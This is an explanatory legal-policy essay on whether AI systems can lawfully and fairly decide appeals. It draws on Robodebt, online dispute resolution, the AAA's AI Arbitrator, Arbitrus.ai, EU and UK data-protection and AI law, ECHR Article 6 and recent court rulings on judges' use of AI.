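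Robodebt's failure was probably the fault of a dishonest government rather than the machine-first design, since an honest department would have switched the software off after the first few defeats at the tribunal. But the government had hoped to save billions of dollars, and an agency with that much at stake has a strong motive to treat each defeat as an exception. The tribunal was human, looked at the facts afresh and could cancel the debt, so review worked in hundreds of individual cases even though oversight of the whole system failed.

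If one AI system had heard every appeal and rejected averaging each time, the department could not have pointed to tribunal members who disagreed. If the system had accepted averaging, hundreds of people would have lost appeals that they won before human members. Disagreement among human members makes it easier for an agency to ignore the right answer, but also makes it more likely that at least one member will reach it.

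### Making one ruling count for everyone

The law that set up a new Australian tribunal is meant to close these gaps through five changes that Kyrou describes. The tribunal's leaders must look for patterns of error and report them to ministers and agencies. A senior panel can take a case that raises a wider issue, and members must then consider its ruling in similar cases. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend and must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications. The law also revives the Administrative Review Council, a watchdog over government decision-making that lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, just as Robodebt was starting.

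Kyrou thinks that together these measures would have brought the scheme before the senior panel by about March 2017. He concedes that the department could have avoided a ruling there. An agency might, for instance, drop the debt whenever it seemed likely to lose a test case, leaving the panel with nothing to decide. The duty to report patterns is harder to escape, because dozens of abandoned debts are themselves a pattern. But all five mechanisms depend on people bringing cases, and if almost nobody appeals, the tribunal has few cases in which to find a pattern.

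### The errors nobody contests

The government wrongly took money from nearly 900 people for every first-tier decision that questioned averaging. Some of them may have had a debt corrected in other ways, and the two counts do not cover exactly the same group, but the tribunal cannot have reached more than a tiny fraction of the mistakes.

The same arithmetic works for any agency. Let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal, *s* the share of those appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of unappealed refusals that are wrong. Out of *N* refusals, appeals correct *N* × *a* × *s* mistakes, and *N* × (1 − *a*) × *u* remain. An agency can count its appeals and how many succeed, but it can measure *u* only by reviewing refusals that nobody appealed.

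If 40 per cent of appeals succeed at the agency with 100,000 refusals and 2,000 appeals, those appeals correct 800 mistakes. The number of mistakes that appeals miss depends entirely on *u*.

| Share of uncontested refusals that are wrong | Mistakes nobody corrects | Share of all mistakes that appeals correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent, the same as in appeals | 39,200 | 2 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9,800 | 8 per cent |
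| 1 per cent | 980 | 45 per cent |

The first row assumes that the people who appeal are typical of everyone the agency refuses, which is probably untrue. Someone who resigned on a whim and knows the rules is unlikely to appeal, so uncontested refusals may well be correct more often than contested ones. But the difference would have to be very large for appeals to catch most of the mistakes. Uncorrected mistakes outnumber corrected ones whenever *u* / *s* is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*). If 2 per cent appeal, a contested refusal would have to be 49 times as likely to be wrong as an uncontested one for appeals to correct even half of the mistakes, whatever the success rate. All of this assumes that the appeal decisions are correct.

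People also give up for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. Robodebt reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, so someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from five or six years earlier. Ana has a reason to fight because she knows that her employer's form is false. A colleague who did resign, because the manager had stopped paying her, may not know that unpaid wages could count as good cause, and may accept the refusal.

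The type of mistake matters too. When an employer fills in one form wrongly, the person affected is more likely than others to appeal, so mistakes are overrepresented among contested refusals. When the software's rule is wrong, as with averaging, the mistake affects people whether or not they appeal, and the first row of the table is closer to the truth. Human officials can also share a misconception, but it rarely reaches every office on the same day.

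Agencies could measure *u* directly by drawing a random sample of uncontested refusals and having someone decide them afresh. This sample would be random, unlike the appeals that Shapiro compared to random sampling. In Australia such a check would have been cheap, because compliance officers already had the power to ask employers for information. If they had picked a few hundred unchallenged debts at random and obtained the real fortnightly pay, they could have seen how often averaging was wrong without waiting for anyone to appeal.

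## Can online dispute resolution and arbitration work without a human decision-maker?

Someone who challenges a government decision has to use the forum the law provides, but private parties can often choose their own or sign a contract that specifies one. The organisations that run private forums have given software more of the work than most courts have. In *online dispute resolution*, people negotiate, submit evidence and receive any decision through a website, usually without meeting. How far such a system can work without a human depends largely on how many of its disputes need a decision.

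### eBay and the Civil Resolution Tribunal

Most disputes on eBay, the online marketplace, are resolved without a human decision-maker. In a 1999 trial, a human mediator handled about 200 disputes between buyers and sellers, but mediators could not have kept up with the site's growth, so eBay turned to software. Suppose a buyer pays €40 for a jacket that arrives torn. She picks the problem from a list, adds a photograph and says what she wants. The seller has a few days to refund her, offer a partial refund or contest the claim. If they cannot agree, she can ask eBay to step in, and eBay decides from the photographs, messages and delivery records. The loser can ask eBay to look again, usually by sending new evidence.

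Colin Rule, who ran eBay's dispute system until 2011, has said that it handled around 60 million disputes a year and that about 90 per cent closed without any eBay employee taking part. In most of those, the software only passed offers between the buyer and seller until they agreed or one of them gave up, rather than deciding the dispute itself. When eBay does decide, it is not independent, because it writes the rules and earns money when buyers come back. Either side can still go to court, but hardly anyone does over a purchase as small as a €40 jacket.

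British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in 2016, follows a similar sequence inside the public justice system. It hears small claims of up to C$5,000 and disputes between owners in blocks of flats, among other matters. People start with the Solution Explorer, a free question-and-answer tool that explains their legal position and offers template letters. If that does not settle the matter, one side files a claim and the two negotiate online. A human case manager then tries to broker an agreement. If that fails, a tribunal member decides, usually on written submissions, and the winner can enforce the order like a court judgment.

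Until 2022, the loser of a small claim could object to the decision and start again in the Provincial Court. Now the loser has to ask the province's Supreme Court for judicial review, which checks the decision for errors but does not rehear the case. This limited review is defensible when an independent human has already weighed the evidence. If the tribunal replaced its members with an AI system, the first human to look at a case would be a judge with little power to reconsider the facts. Tsfayo, the London tenant who lost her housing benefit, had a similar problem because the High Court could not decide for itself whether she was telling the truth.

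### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

Neither of these systems needs AI to judge who is right. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations, has brought AI into that step. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), it launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone, after training the model on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards. It has since opened the service to two-party, documents-only commercial disputes.

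The American Arbitration Association (AAA) sets out the procedure in its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026). A roofer who says a contractor owes her $20,000 would file her claim online and pay $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and a human arbitrator's pay. The contractor has ten business days to accept the process. If he refuses, and their contract provides for AAA arbitration, the case goes to an ordinary AAA arbitrator. If he accepts, both sides send in their arguments and documents, and there is no hearing. The AI system summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties comment on the summaries. It then drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it.

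The commenting stage lets parties correct a misunderstanding before anyone decides the case, an opportunity most human tribunals do not offer. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, observes that parties often feel the judge or arbitrator misunderstood their evidence or arguments. If Ana had seen a summary of her case that mentioned only the employer's form, she could have pointed out that it left out the conversation with her manager.

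The human's role is harder to assess. The AAA says on its *AI Arbitrator* page that a human always decides the outcome. But under the rules, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the human then reviews. Both descriptions can be accurate if the arbitrator studies the file closely, but the parties have almost no way to check whether this happened, because they see neither the AI's analysis of the main issues nor its draft award. Travers Smith, another law firm, suggests that parties would want to know in each case whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. The AAA could at least publish how often its arbitrators change the result.

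Two other rules weaken the check. First, the AI system selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster, and the rules give no criteria for the choice. A party can object to an arbitrator for bias or lack of diligence, and the AAA will remove that person, but the AI system also picks the replacement. It would be simpler if the system under review had no part in choosing its reviewer. Second, after signing, the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. If the draft misread the contract and the arbitrator missed the mistake, the roofer cannot ask for that point to be reconsidered.

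There is very little evidence yet of how the service works in practice. By March 2026 it had not issued a single award, partly because both parties have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The American Arbitration Association (AAA) nevertheless advertises "early results" of 20 to 25 per cent faster resolution and savings of at least 35 per cent. These figures probably began as projections, because the article that reported no awards attributed much the same figures to the AAA. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported another AAA estimate, that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would be a cut of 40 to 50 per cent, twice the advertised improvement. If both sides use all the time the rules allow, even a case with no counterclaim takes 45 business days, or nine weeks,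 not counting the stage at which they comment on the summaries.

In March 2026 the AAA added a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision based on the documents it submits. The AAA hopes the tool will ease doubts about the real service. According to the American Arbitration Association (2026), the simulator applies the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. A contractor with dozens of disputes a year could therefore try several versions of an argument and keep whichever one wins, which nobody can do with a human arbitrator. The roofer could do the same, but with only one dispute she has less practice and less to gain.

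### An award with no human arbitrator

Fortuna Arbitration, a start-up, launched Arbitrus.ai in early 2025 as a service in which software makes the whole decision. The company claims that the system can fully replace human arbitrators, decide within 72 hours and cut the average cost of an arbitration from $100,000 to $10,000, as reported in LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge* (2025). According to Legaltech Hub, a directory of legal software, the parties upload documents, photographs and video testimony, exchange evidence and file a full brief. They can cross-examine witnesses if necessary, and the software can request more information before it issues a binding decision.

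These are the company's own claims, and the price comparison is skewed in its favor. A few very large cases can raise an average, and the AAA charges a claimant $2,500 for an award that a human signs in a case without witnesses. Fortuna's founders also have an unusually open commercial interest in the scholarly debate. They and Jack Kieffaber, a federal judicial clerk, wrote a law review article called *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (2025).

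Arbitrus.ai's developers chose arbitration rather than the courts for a legal reason. According to LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025), they designed the system for private contract disputes and to operate under the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 American statute that makes courts enforce arbitration agreements. If Arbitrus.ai counts as an arbitrator, a court should enforce its award. If it doesn't, the customer may have paid for an opinion that isn't binding.

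### What arbitration law requires

French law allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator in a domestic case, and Dutch law also refers to natural persons. Japan's Arbitration Act sets no strict qualifications for arbitrators, but Kosada Law, a small law site, points out that its rules on challenging an arbitrator, and on an arbitrator's resignation or death, presuppose a human being.

The American statute does not clearly define arbitration. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that its drafters "were not thinking about robot arbitrators". She reads it as basically requiring courts to enforce agreements and awards according to their terms, which might cover a machine if the parties chose one. But she also questions whether courts could enforce an award that no human had approved.

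Most of the profession's rules give little guidance on AI. Mondaq found no express provisions on it in the rules of the London, Singapore and Paris-based institutions it examined, or in those of the UN's trade law commission. Bolado (2026), in *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority*, reports that the Paris body, the International Chamber of Commerce, is preparing a protocol that will keep decisions with the arbitrator. The AAA's general guidance from March 2025 requires arbitrators to check AI output against primary sources, keep complete control over the decision and disclose their use of generative AI when it materially affects the process or the reasoning.

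Breaking such guidance may have no effect on the award, because American courts can set one aside only on narrow grounds. The statute lists corruption or fraud, evident bias, misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, and arbitrators exceeding their powers, but not ordinary mistakes of law or fact. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, says that courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubts that an invented citation alone would undo an award.

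The most promising ground for challenging an AI award is probably that the arbitrator exceeded their powers. Someone whose contract provided for an arbitrator could argue that the person who signed the award had let a machine decide the case. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant against the video game company Valve made this argument, accusing an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case in 2024 and of combining claims without consent. In December 2025 a federal court in California dismissed his petition without ruling on either point, because the dispute raised no question of federal law and the amount at stake fell short of the $75,000 that would otherwise have let the court hear it. Cheap AI arbitration will attract mostly small disputes, so federal judges may seldom decide the question, and it could fall to state courts.

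Legislators may answer this question first. On 29 January 2026, the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI and sent it to the state Assembly. Horton thinks a complete ban could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which overrides state policies that interfere with the fundamentals of arbitration.

American arbitration law may therefore require a human to sign an award but do little to ensure that the award is sound. If a human signs an error-filled draft without reading it, the award has a reasonable chance of being enforceable, while a careful AI system's award may not be enforceable if nobody signs it. That is awkward for anyone who wants a human involved mainly to guard against mistakes.

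### Appeals against content removal

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most platforms since February 2024, requires human involvement when a platform reviews complaints about its moderation decisions. Under Article 20, if a platform removes someone's post or account, that person has at least six months to complain to it free of charge. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

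A requirement for human involvement could mean that a person looks at every complaint, or that staff supervise a system that handles most complaints, sampling its decisions and taking over the difficult ones. The second reading is easier to apply on a platform with millions of complaints, but it comes close to replacing review of individual cases with oversight of the system. A platform that gave a moderator ten seconds per complaint to confirm the software's proposal would satisfy the wording more clearly than one that had experts study one complaint in a hundred, although the experts might catch more mistakes.

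Under Article 21, a user who loses, or who would rather not complain to the platform first, can go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be financially independent of platforms and users and may not link their members' pay to the outcome of a dispute. They normally have 90 days to decide. Their decisions do not bind the platform, and the user can go to court at any stage. The Act does not repeat the ban on solely automated decisions for these bodies, though its reference to "members" suggests legislators expected people to sit on them.

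According to the European Commission, the certified bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, a body based in Dublin, issued more than 1,500 decisions in roughly its first ten months and ruled against the platform in over three-quarters of them. That share includes cases users won because the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so it overstates how often reviewers disagreed with the platform on the merits.

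These rates suggest that independent review finds many mistakes that a platform's own process does not correct. As with benefit appeals, the rates do not show how often uncontested decisions are wrong. The certified bodies also have a mild incentive to please users, because users choose which body to approach. They review only a tiny share of cases, since platforms log billions of moderation decisions a year in the Commission's public database. An AI-run body could hear far more disputes, but it might reverse a smaller share of decisions if it made the same mistakes as the platforms' software.

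### Is consent enough?

Defenders of AI arbitration can say that none of this matters when both sides chose it. Courts enforce an arbitrator's award because the parties agreed to accept it. If the roofer and the contractor both prefer a quick answer from a machine to a slow one from a person, it's hard to see whom a court would protect by refusing to enforce the machine's decision.

Consent gives the loser a good reason to accept the result, but it does not turn the process into review. Two neighbours can agree to settle a boundary dispute by tossing a coin, and the loser may then be bound by the toss, but nobody has considered their arguments. An AI-run forum that hears an appeal still has to meet the conditions for genuine review, whatever the parties have agreed to.

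The argument is also weaker outside deals between businesses of similar strength. If Ana's warehouse contract had sent pay disputes to an AI arbitrator, she could have avoided that only by turning down the job. For now the AAA lets a respondent decline the AI process, but Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can also agree to it in advance. The AAA expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes, where people usually agree in advance by accepting a standard form that few of them read.

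American courts sometimes refuse to enforce one-sided arbitration clauses. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) cites *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024) for the principle that an arbitration provider's rules can be so one-sided that the whole arbitration requirement is unenforceable. The federal appeals court in that case objected to several of the provider's rules, including a right of appeal that in practice favoured the company. It would probably examine just as closely a clause that gave customers an AI arbitrator and let only the company appeal to a human.

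A choice also needs an alternative that the person can use. The AAA faces a proposed class action by consumers who accuse it of monopolising consumer arbitration. Varona (2026) reports in *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed* that it asked a court to dismiss the case, arguing that the consumers want to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into. Even if the AAA wins, a worker who turns down the AI process may face a slower and more expensive one, and people with little money will tend to "choose" the machine. They would be consenting in a sense, but that would be little evidence that they think the machine has a right to decide.

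Agreeing to a first decision by an AI system is different from agreeing to an appeal before one. In American arbitration, however, someone who accepts an AI arbitrator also gives up nearly all review of its decision unless the parties agree on a private appeal. Courts will not reconsider the merits, and in *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008) the Supreme Court held that parties cannot by contract expand the Federal Arbitration Act's grounds for overturning or changing an award. For private appeals, the American Arbitration Association has had optional rules since 2013 under which a second panel looks for serious errors of law and clearly wrong findings of fact. People who accept a human arbitrator give up the same review, but a flaw in a widely used model affects many more cases.

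It also matters when Ana agrees to an AI appeal. When she signs her contract, she cannot know what a future award will get wrong. If she is offered an appeal to a second AI system after she loses, she can read the award and judge whether that system is likely to notice the problem, provided she knows whether the two systems share a model. If she could have had a human instead at no extra cost, it would be difficult to argue that her choice lacked force.

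But two parties can waive only their own interests. The AAA keeps awards confidential, so if its AI system misread the same common clause fifty times, the next roofer with that clause would not know. Unpublished tribunal rulings helped Robodebt survive in the same way. Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, argues that the growth of alternatives to court has already marginalised judges, and each private award removes a case from which a court could have made a rule for everyone.

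None of this helps an agency that wants an AI system to hear Ana's real appeal, which is about her unemployment benefit. She never signed a contract with the agency and cannot take her claim to another one, so any right to decide her appeal has to come from public law.

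## Does the law require a human to hear the appeal?

Governments of most of the world's population have endorsed some kind of right to a human decision, usually in AI ethics guidelines and occasionally in statutes. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), distinguishes three forms of this right. Under a *right to contest*, an AI system may decide, but anyone who objects can have a human review the result. Under a *right to opt out*, the person can have a human decide instead. An *exclusion* bars machines from making some kinds of decisions, whatever the person wants.

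If Ana had a right to contest, the agency's software could refuse her claim, and a human would then hear her appeal. A right to opt out would have let her ask for an official instead before the software read her employer's form, though few claimants think to ask before something goes wrong. An exclusion would stop the agency from using the software on claims like hers, even for people who would prefer a same-day answer.

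### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision.

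In the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it, even though its wording sounds like an opt-out. Where an exception applies, the person has at least the right to human intervention, to put their point of view and to contest the decision. The Court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must offer these safeguards too. Ana's agency could therefore use its software only under a law that also gave her a way to reach a human.

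*SCHUFA* was the first case on Article 22 to reach the Court (Biber 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). A bank had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The judgment could affect forums in which software drafts a ruling and a human signs it. If the human nearly always adopts the draft, the losing party could argue that the draft was the real decision. The Court's reasoning may not fully apply, because it was closing a gap that arose when two organisations split the work. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it had decided nothing, while the bank had decided but could not explain the score. An agency that runs its own software can't rely on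 that division.

Biber reports that in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated several processes at the ride platforms Uber and Ola as automated decisions, including setting prices and closing drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber's staff had some part in closing accounts, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic.

Article 22 may still allow a machine to hear the objection. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) points out that this depends on whether the safeguards always apply together. If they do, a human probably has to take part in the new decision. If people can contest a decision without also asking for human intervention, the organisation could answer with another automated decision. On that reading, an agency could send every appeal to a second AI system unless the claimant asked for a person. *SCHUFA* lists the safeguards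 together as a minimum, which favours the first reading but does not settle the point. Even on the second reading, the second system's ruling would be a new automated decision about Ana, and she could then ask for a human.

To contest a decision, people need to know how the organisation reached it. *Counterfactual Explanations* found no explicit link in the GDPR between explaining a decision and contesting it, but the Court of Justice made that link in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, so that she could use her rights under Article 22, and that giving her a formula would not be enough.

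### France and the United Kingdom

France has the clearest rule about appeals. In 2018 its parliament passed a law that let public bodies make individual decisions by algorithm alone. Opponents challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which checks French laws against the constitution. They argued that officials would stop assessing individual cases, and that self-learning software might rewrite its own rules until nobody knew what they were.

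In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the law because of the conditions it sets. The administration must tell people that an algorithm made the decision, and explain its main features if they ask. It may not let an algorithm alone decide using sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. People must also be able to appeal to the administration, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. Unless sensitive data is involved, French law therefore allows an algorithm alone to make the first decision but not to decide the appeal.

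The Council added that the administration must control its algorithm well enough to explain to people, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. The administration therefore may not rely solely on a system that can revise its own rules without the administration's control. An LLM does not necessarily change its own rules after training, but few agencies could explain in detail how an LLM reached a decision to refuse.

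An amendment in the Sénat, the upper house, would have gone further by limiting software to applying the law strictly to facts that someone had established by other means. Software could then have calculated how many weeks of benefit Ana was due, but could not have concluded from a form that she had resigned. The final law left out this restriction.

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU and then loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, drops the general prohibition and keeps a strict rule only for significant decisions that use sensitive data. Otherwise, organisations may let software decide as long as they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

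The British Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The definition should cover a decision that an official signs without reading. But a minister whose department wanted to clear a backlog of appeals could use the regulations to count minimal involvement as meaningful.

### The EU's AI Act

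The GDPR protects people subject to automated decisions, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates those who make and use AI systems. The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Makers must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop it. Courts that use one must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it.

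These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will apply to courts and benefits agencies from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The Act's preamble comes close to excluding AI judges, stating that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Preambles guide interpretation but create no duties of their own, and the Act's list of banned practices does not include AI judges. The article on high-risk systems describes systems that assist a judicial authority, which does not fit well with a system that replaces one.

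The Act might not help Ana. It lists systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but its definition of AI leaves out software that only executes rules written by people. A program that refuses everyone whose form has the "resigned" box ticked would probably fall outside that definition, as would Robodebt's averaging.

### Does "tribunal" mean humans?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not say that a tribunal must be human, and its drafters in 1950 had no reason to say so. In *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka*, a 2026 article, Farooqui notes that the European courts have not yet had a case involving a machine judge and argues that the requirement of a human judge is implicit.

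*Why a Human Court?* (Górski, 2023) gives the most detailed argument from the case law. Górski, a Polish law professor, thinks a machine could in theory meet the requirement of independence, because technical safeguards could keep improper outside pressure from reaching its decisions. Whoever designs it or chooses its training data can influence its rulings, but upbringing, education and prejudice also shape a human judge. Farooqui misreads him as saying that an algorithmic court could never be independent. Górski adds that experts can inspect a dataset but not a judge's mind. That seems too hopeful about LLMs, since companies rarely publish all their training data and the data would not show why a model ruled against Ana.

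Górski's objection is about fairness. The European Court of Human Rights requires a tribunal to truly hear the parties, which means properly examining their arguments and evidence. Górski doubts that a machine can do this.

- Judges have to apply the law in line with changing attitudes. In free speech cases, for example, they ask how much exaggeration the public accepts in criticism.
- Nobody can specify in advance what evidence a case will contain, or how the pieces will bear on each other.
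- Courts are a check on governments and parliaments. They have to sense when the other branches have failed badly enough that judges should interpret the law more boldly.

These are all claims about what machines can do, and Górski limits his conclusion to AI "in its current state of development", which meant 2023. He also makes an exception for simple orders to pay undisputed invoices. If a machine can give an invoice proper consideration, the word "tribunal" does not rule machines out, and the exception could widen as machines improve. His point about evidence now holds up least well, because LLMs can read letters, photographs and transcripts that nobody described to them beforehand. His point about checking governments matters a great deal in a constitutional court but very little in a dispute over 1,200 euros.

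Two further arguments for reading the law to require a human don't depend on the state of technology. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights said that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, which means technical competence and moral integrity. Software might be technically competent, but it is odd to credit it with moral integrity. According to Farooqui, Zou and Lefley (2025) read Article 6 in the light of human dignity and conclude that it includes a right to be heard by a human.

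The contrary reading relies on the same Court's definition of a tribunal by its function, which is to decide matters within its competence on the basis of rules of law and after a prescribed procedure. The Court also explains being "heard" as having one's case properly examined. It interprets the Convention in the light of present-day conditions, an approach that could as easily extend "tribunal" to machines as protect its human meaning. A European judge would probably still require a human today, because every case on Article 6 has assumed one. But that assumption was never argued, so it is weaker authority than the number of cases suggests.

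The answer determines how much a human court has to do afterwards. As Tsfayo's case showed, a later court can repair a defective first appeal only if it can decide the questions that matter. If only humans can form a tribunal, Ana's agency could still send her appeal to an AI system, as long as a human court could then decide for itself whether she or her manager was telling the truth. If an AI system can be a tribunal, a human court that checks only for legal error might be enough, and for most people the system's findings of fact would be final.

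Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, considers that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires "access to a human judge" (*Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, 2025). Her reading covers Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which resembles Article 6 but applies in many more countries. Her reports do not bind states, and she presents this reading as her view without arguing for it from the treaty's text. The judges she consulted agreed that AI must never make the final decision, but for different reasons. Some thought that family cases need human understanding, some that only a human verdict respects a criminal defendant's dignity, and others that AI cannot reason.

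"Access" is compatible with much automation. Satterthwaite writes that people with small claims, who may depend heavily on the money, should not have to give up human adjudication. Her position would still allow a machine to hear the claims of people who agreed to it. She also quotes Pakistan's Supreme Court, which held in 2025 that the legitimacy of justice stems from "the belief that a fellow human has truly listened", though people could believe this even if the judge had not listened.

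### Guidelines and court policies

Most rules written specifically for AI in courts are not binding laws. In a 2023 UNESCO survey that Satterthwaite cites, up to 44 per cent of judicial staff had used AI at work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines. UNESCO has since written guidelines for courts and tribunals, which it scheduled for launch on 4 December 2025. Digital Watch reports in *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* that they contain 15 principles and emphasise human oversight and auditability.

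On 4 and 5 December the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted its own *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025). According to the Council of Europe, they focus on legal certainty, judicial independence, effective human oversight, transparency and traceability. One provision gives parties the right to know which parts of a ruling generative AI helped to produce. CEPEJ's 2018 ethical charter went further in recommending that courts tell people about any AI processing of their case and let them object, so that a court can hear them directly. If states made this right to opt out binding, nobody would have to accept an AI-run court.

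Some courts bar judges from using AI to decide cases. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in southern India, issued a policy that prohibits judges in the district courts it supervises from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. Those who break the policy risk disciplinary action. China's highest court also reserves decisions to judges, but it encourages much more use of software in the surrounding work.

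*The right to a human judge*, by the law firm Webber Wentzel, describes a South African case, *FJL v TGO*, an urgent appeal about keeping two children in a private school. Shortly before the hearing, the appellant's lawyers listed 11 discrepancies in the ruling under appeal, including a nonexistent case that the acting judge had cited five times. Judge Opperman thought AI was the most plausible source of the invented case, but made no finding on how the errors arose. He added that if he could have concluded that "the true decision maker was a machine", he would have found a breach of section 34 of the constitution, which guarantees a fair hearing. The remark does not bind other courts because the decision did not depend on it. The firm believes the remark is the first of its kind in the country.

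South Africa's constitution supports the view that a human must hear the appeal better than Article 6 does. It says that any suitably qualified "woman or man" may become a judicial officer, and it requires an oath. But the "woman or man" clause covers only judicial officers, and section 34 also allows disputes to go, where appropriate, to "another independent and impartial tribunal or forum". A benefits agency could argue that an AI appeals body is such a forum. Opperman's reasoning would probably not help the agency much, since he also relied on the idea that a judgment must reflect the judge's own considered view.

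Webber Wentzel mainly worries that nobody could enforce the right. Judges' deliberations are confidential, and courts presume that judges keep their oath. Under guidance for England and Wales, judges generally need not describe their preparatory work, and under New Zealand's they need not disclose using a chatbot. The firm knows of no binding instrument anywhere that obliges a judge to disclose AI use. South Africa may adopt one. According to press reports, an unpublished draft policy there would require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI to a court document and to name the tool.

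### *Phillips v. Parlade*

American courts have said less about whether a judge may delegate. In February 2026 a federal appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told a newspaper about using AI in his work. The court quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial* (2026).

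T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in a Nevada family court case, tried to hold a judge accountable for allegedly relying on software to decide his motions. Judge Mari Parlade had denied five of them together as frivolous because they lacked a heading that local rules require. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Phillips said he had included the heading, but not in capital letters. He took this as proof that software had read the motions and that the judge had not checked its work. The proof is weak, since a hurried human could make the same mistake.

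Phillips sued the judge in federal court, claiming she had violated his right to a fair tribunal. American judges have absolute immunity from such lawsuits, even for errors and malicious acts, unless the act was not judicial or the judge clearly had no jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a ruling made wholly by AI was not a judicial act, because no judge had made it.

On 12 August 2026 the federal court dismissed the case. Berman (2026) explains in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* that the court considered what kind of act the ruling was, not how the judge had produced it. Issuing a ruling in a pending case is a normal judicial function, so the judge kept her immunity. The court did not decide whether she had used AI, or whether using it as alleged would be lawful. Berman adds that nothing in the decision supports the allegation that she used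 it.

The ruling is therefore no precedent for AI judges. Judicial immunity exists so that losing litigants will appeal instead of suing the judge, and Phillips could still have challenged the order. However, an appeal court normally looks at whether a ruling is correct, not at who wrote it. An appeal can correct a wrong ruling, but if a machine made a defensible ruling, a litigant who believes he was owed a human decision may have no practical way to get one.

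### What the human must do, and for whom they work

Rules that require a human seldom say how much that person must do. European data protection regulators went furthest in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22, which call for a reviewer who has the authority and ability to change the decision and who assesses all the relevant data, including anything new from the person affected. Without a standard like that, an organisation can appoint what *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) calls a "token human" to avoid the restrictions on solely automated decisions.

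Satterthwaite points out that checking everything an AI tool did would use up the time it was supposed to save, and concludes that having a human in the loop will often not ensure that the judge really made the decision. Supporters of a right to a human judge disagree on how much human involvement is enough. Farooqui would accept decisions that human judges have "made or superintended", which could include a judge who oversees a machine handling hundreds of cases. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which represents European lawyers, wants a human judge at every stage and no delegation of any part of the decision.

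The rules also differ on whether the human has to be independent of whoever decided first.

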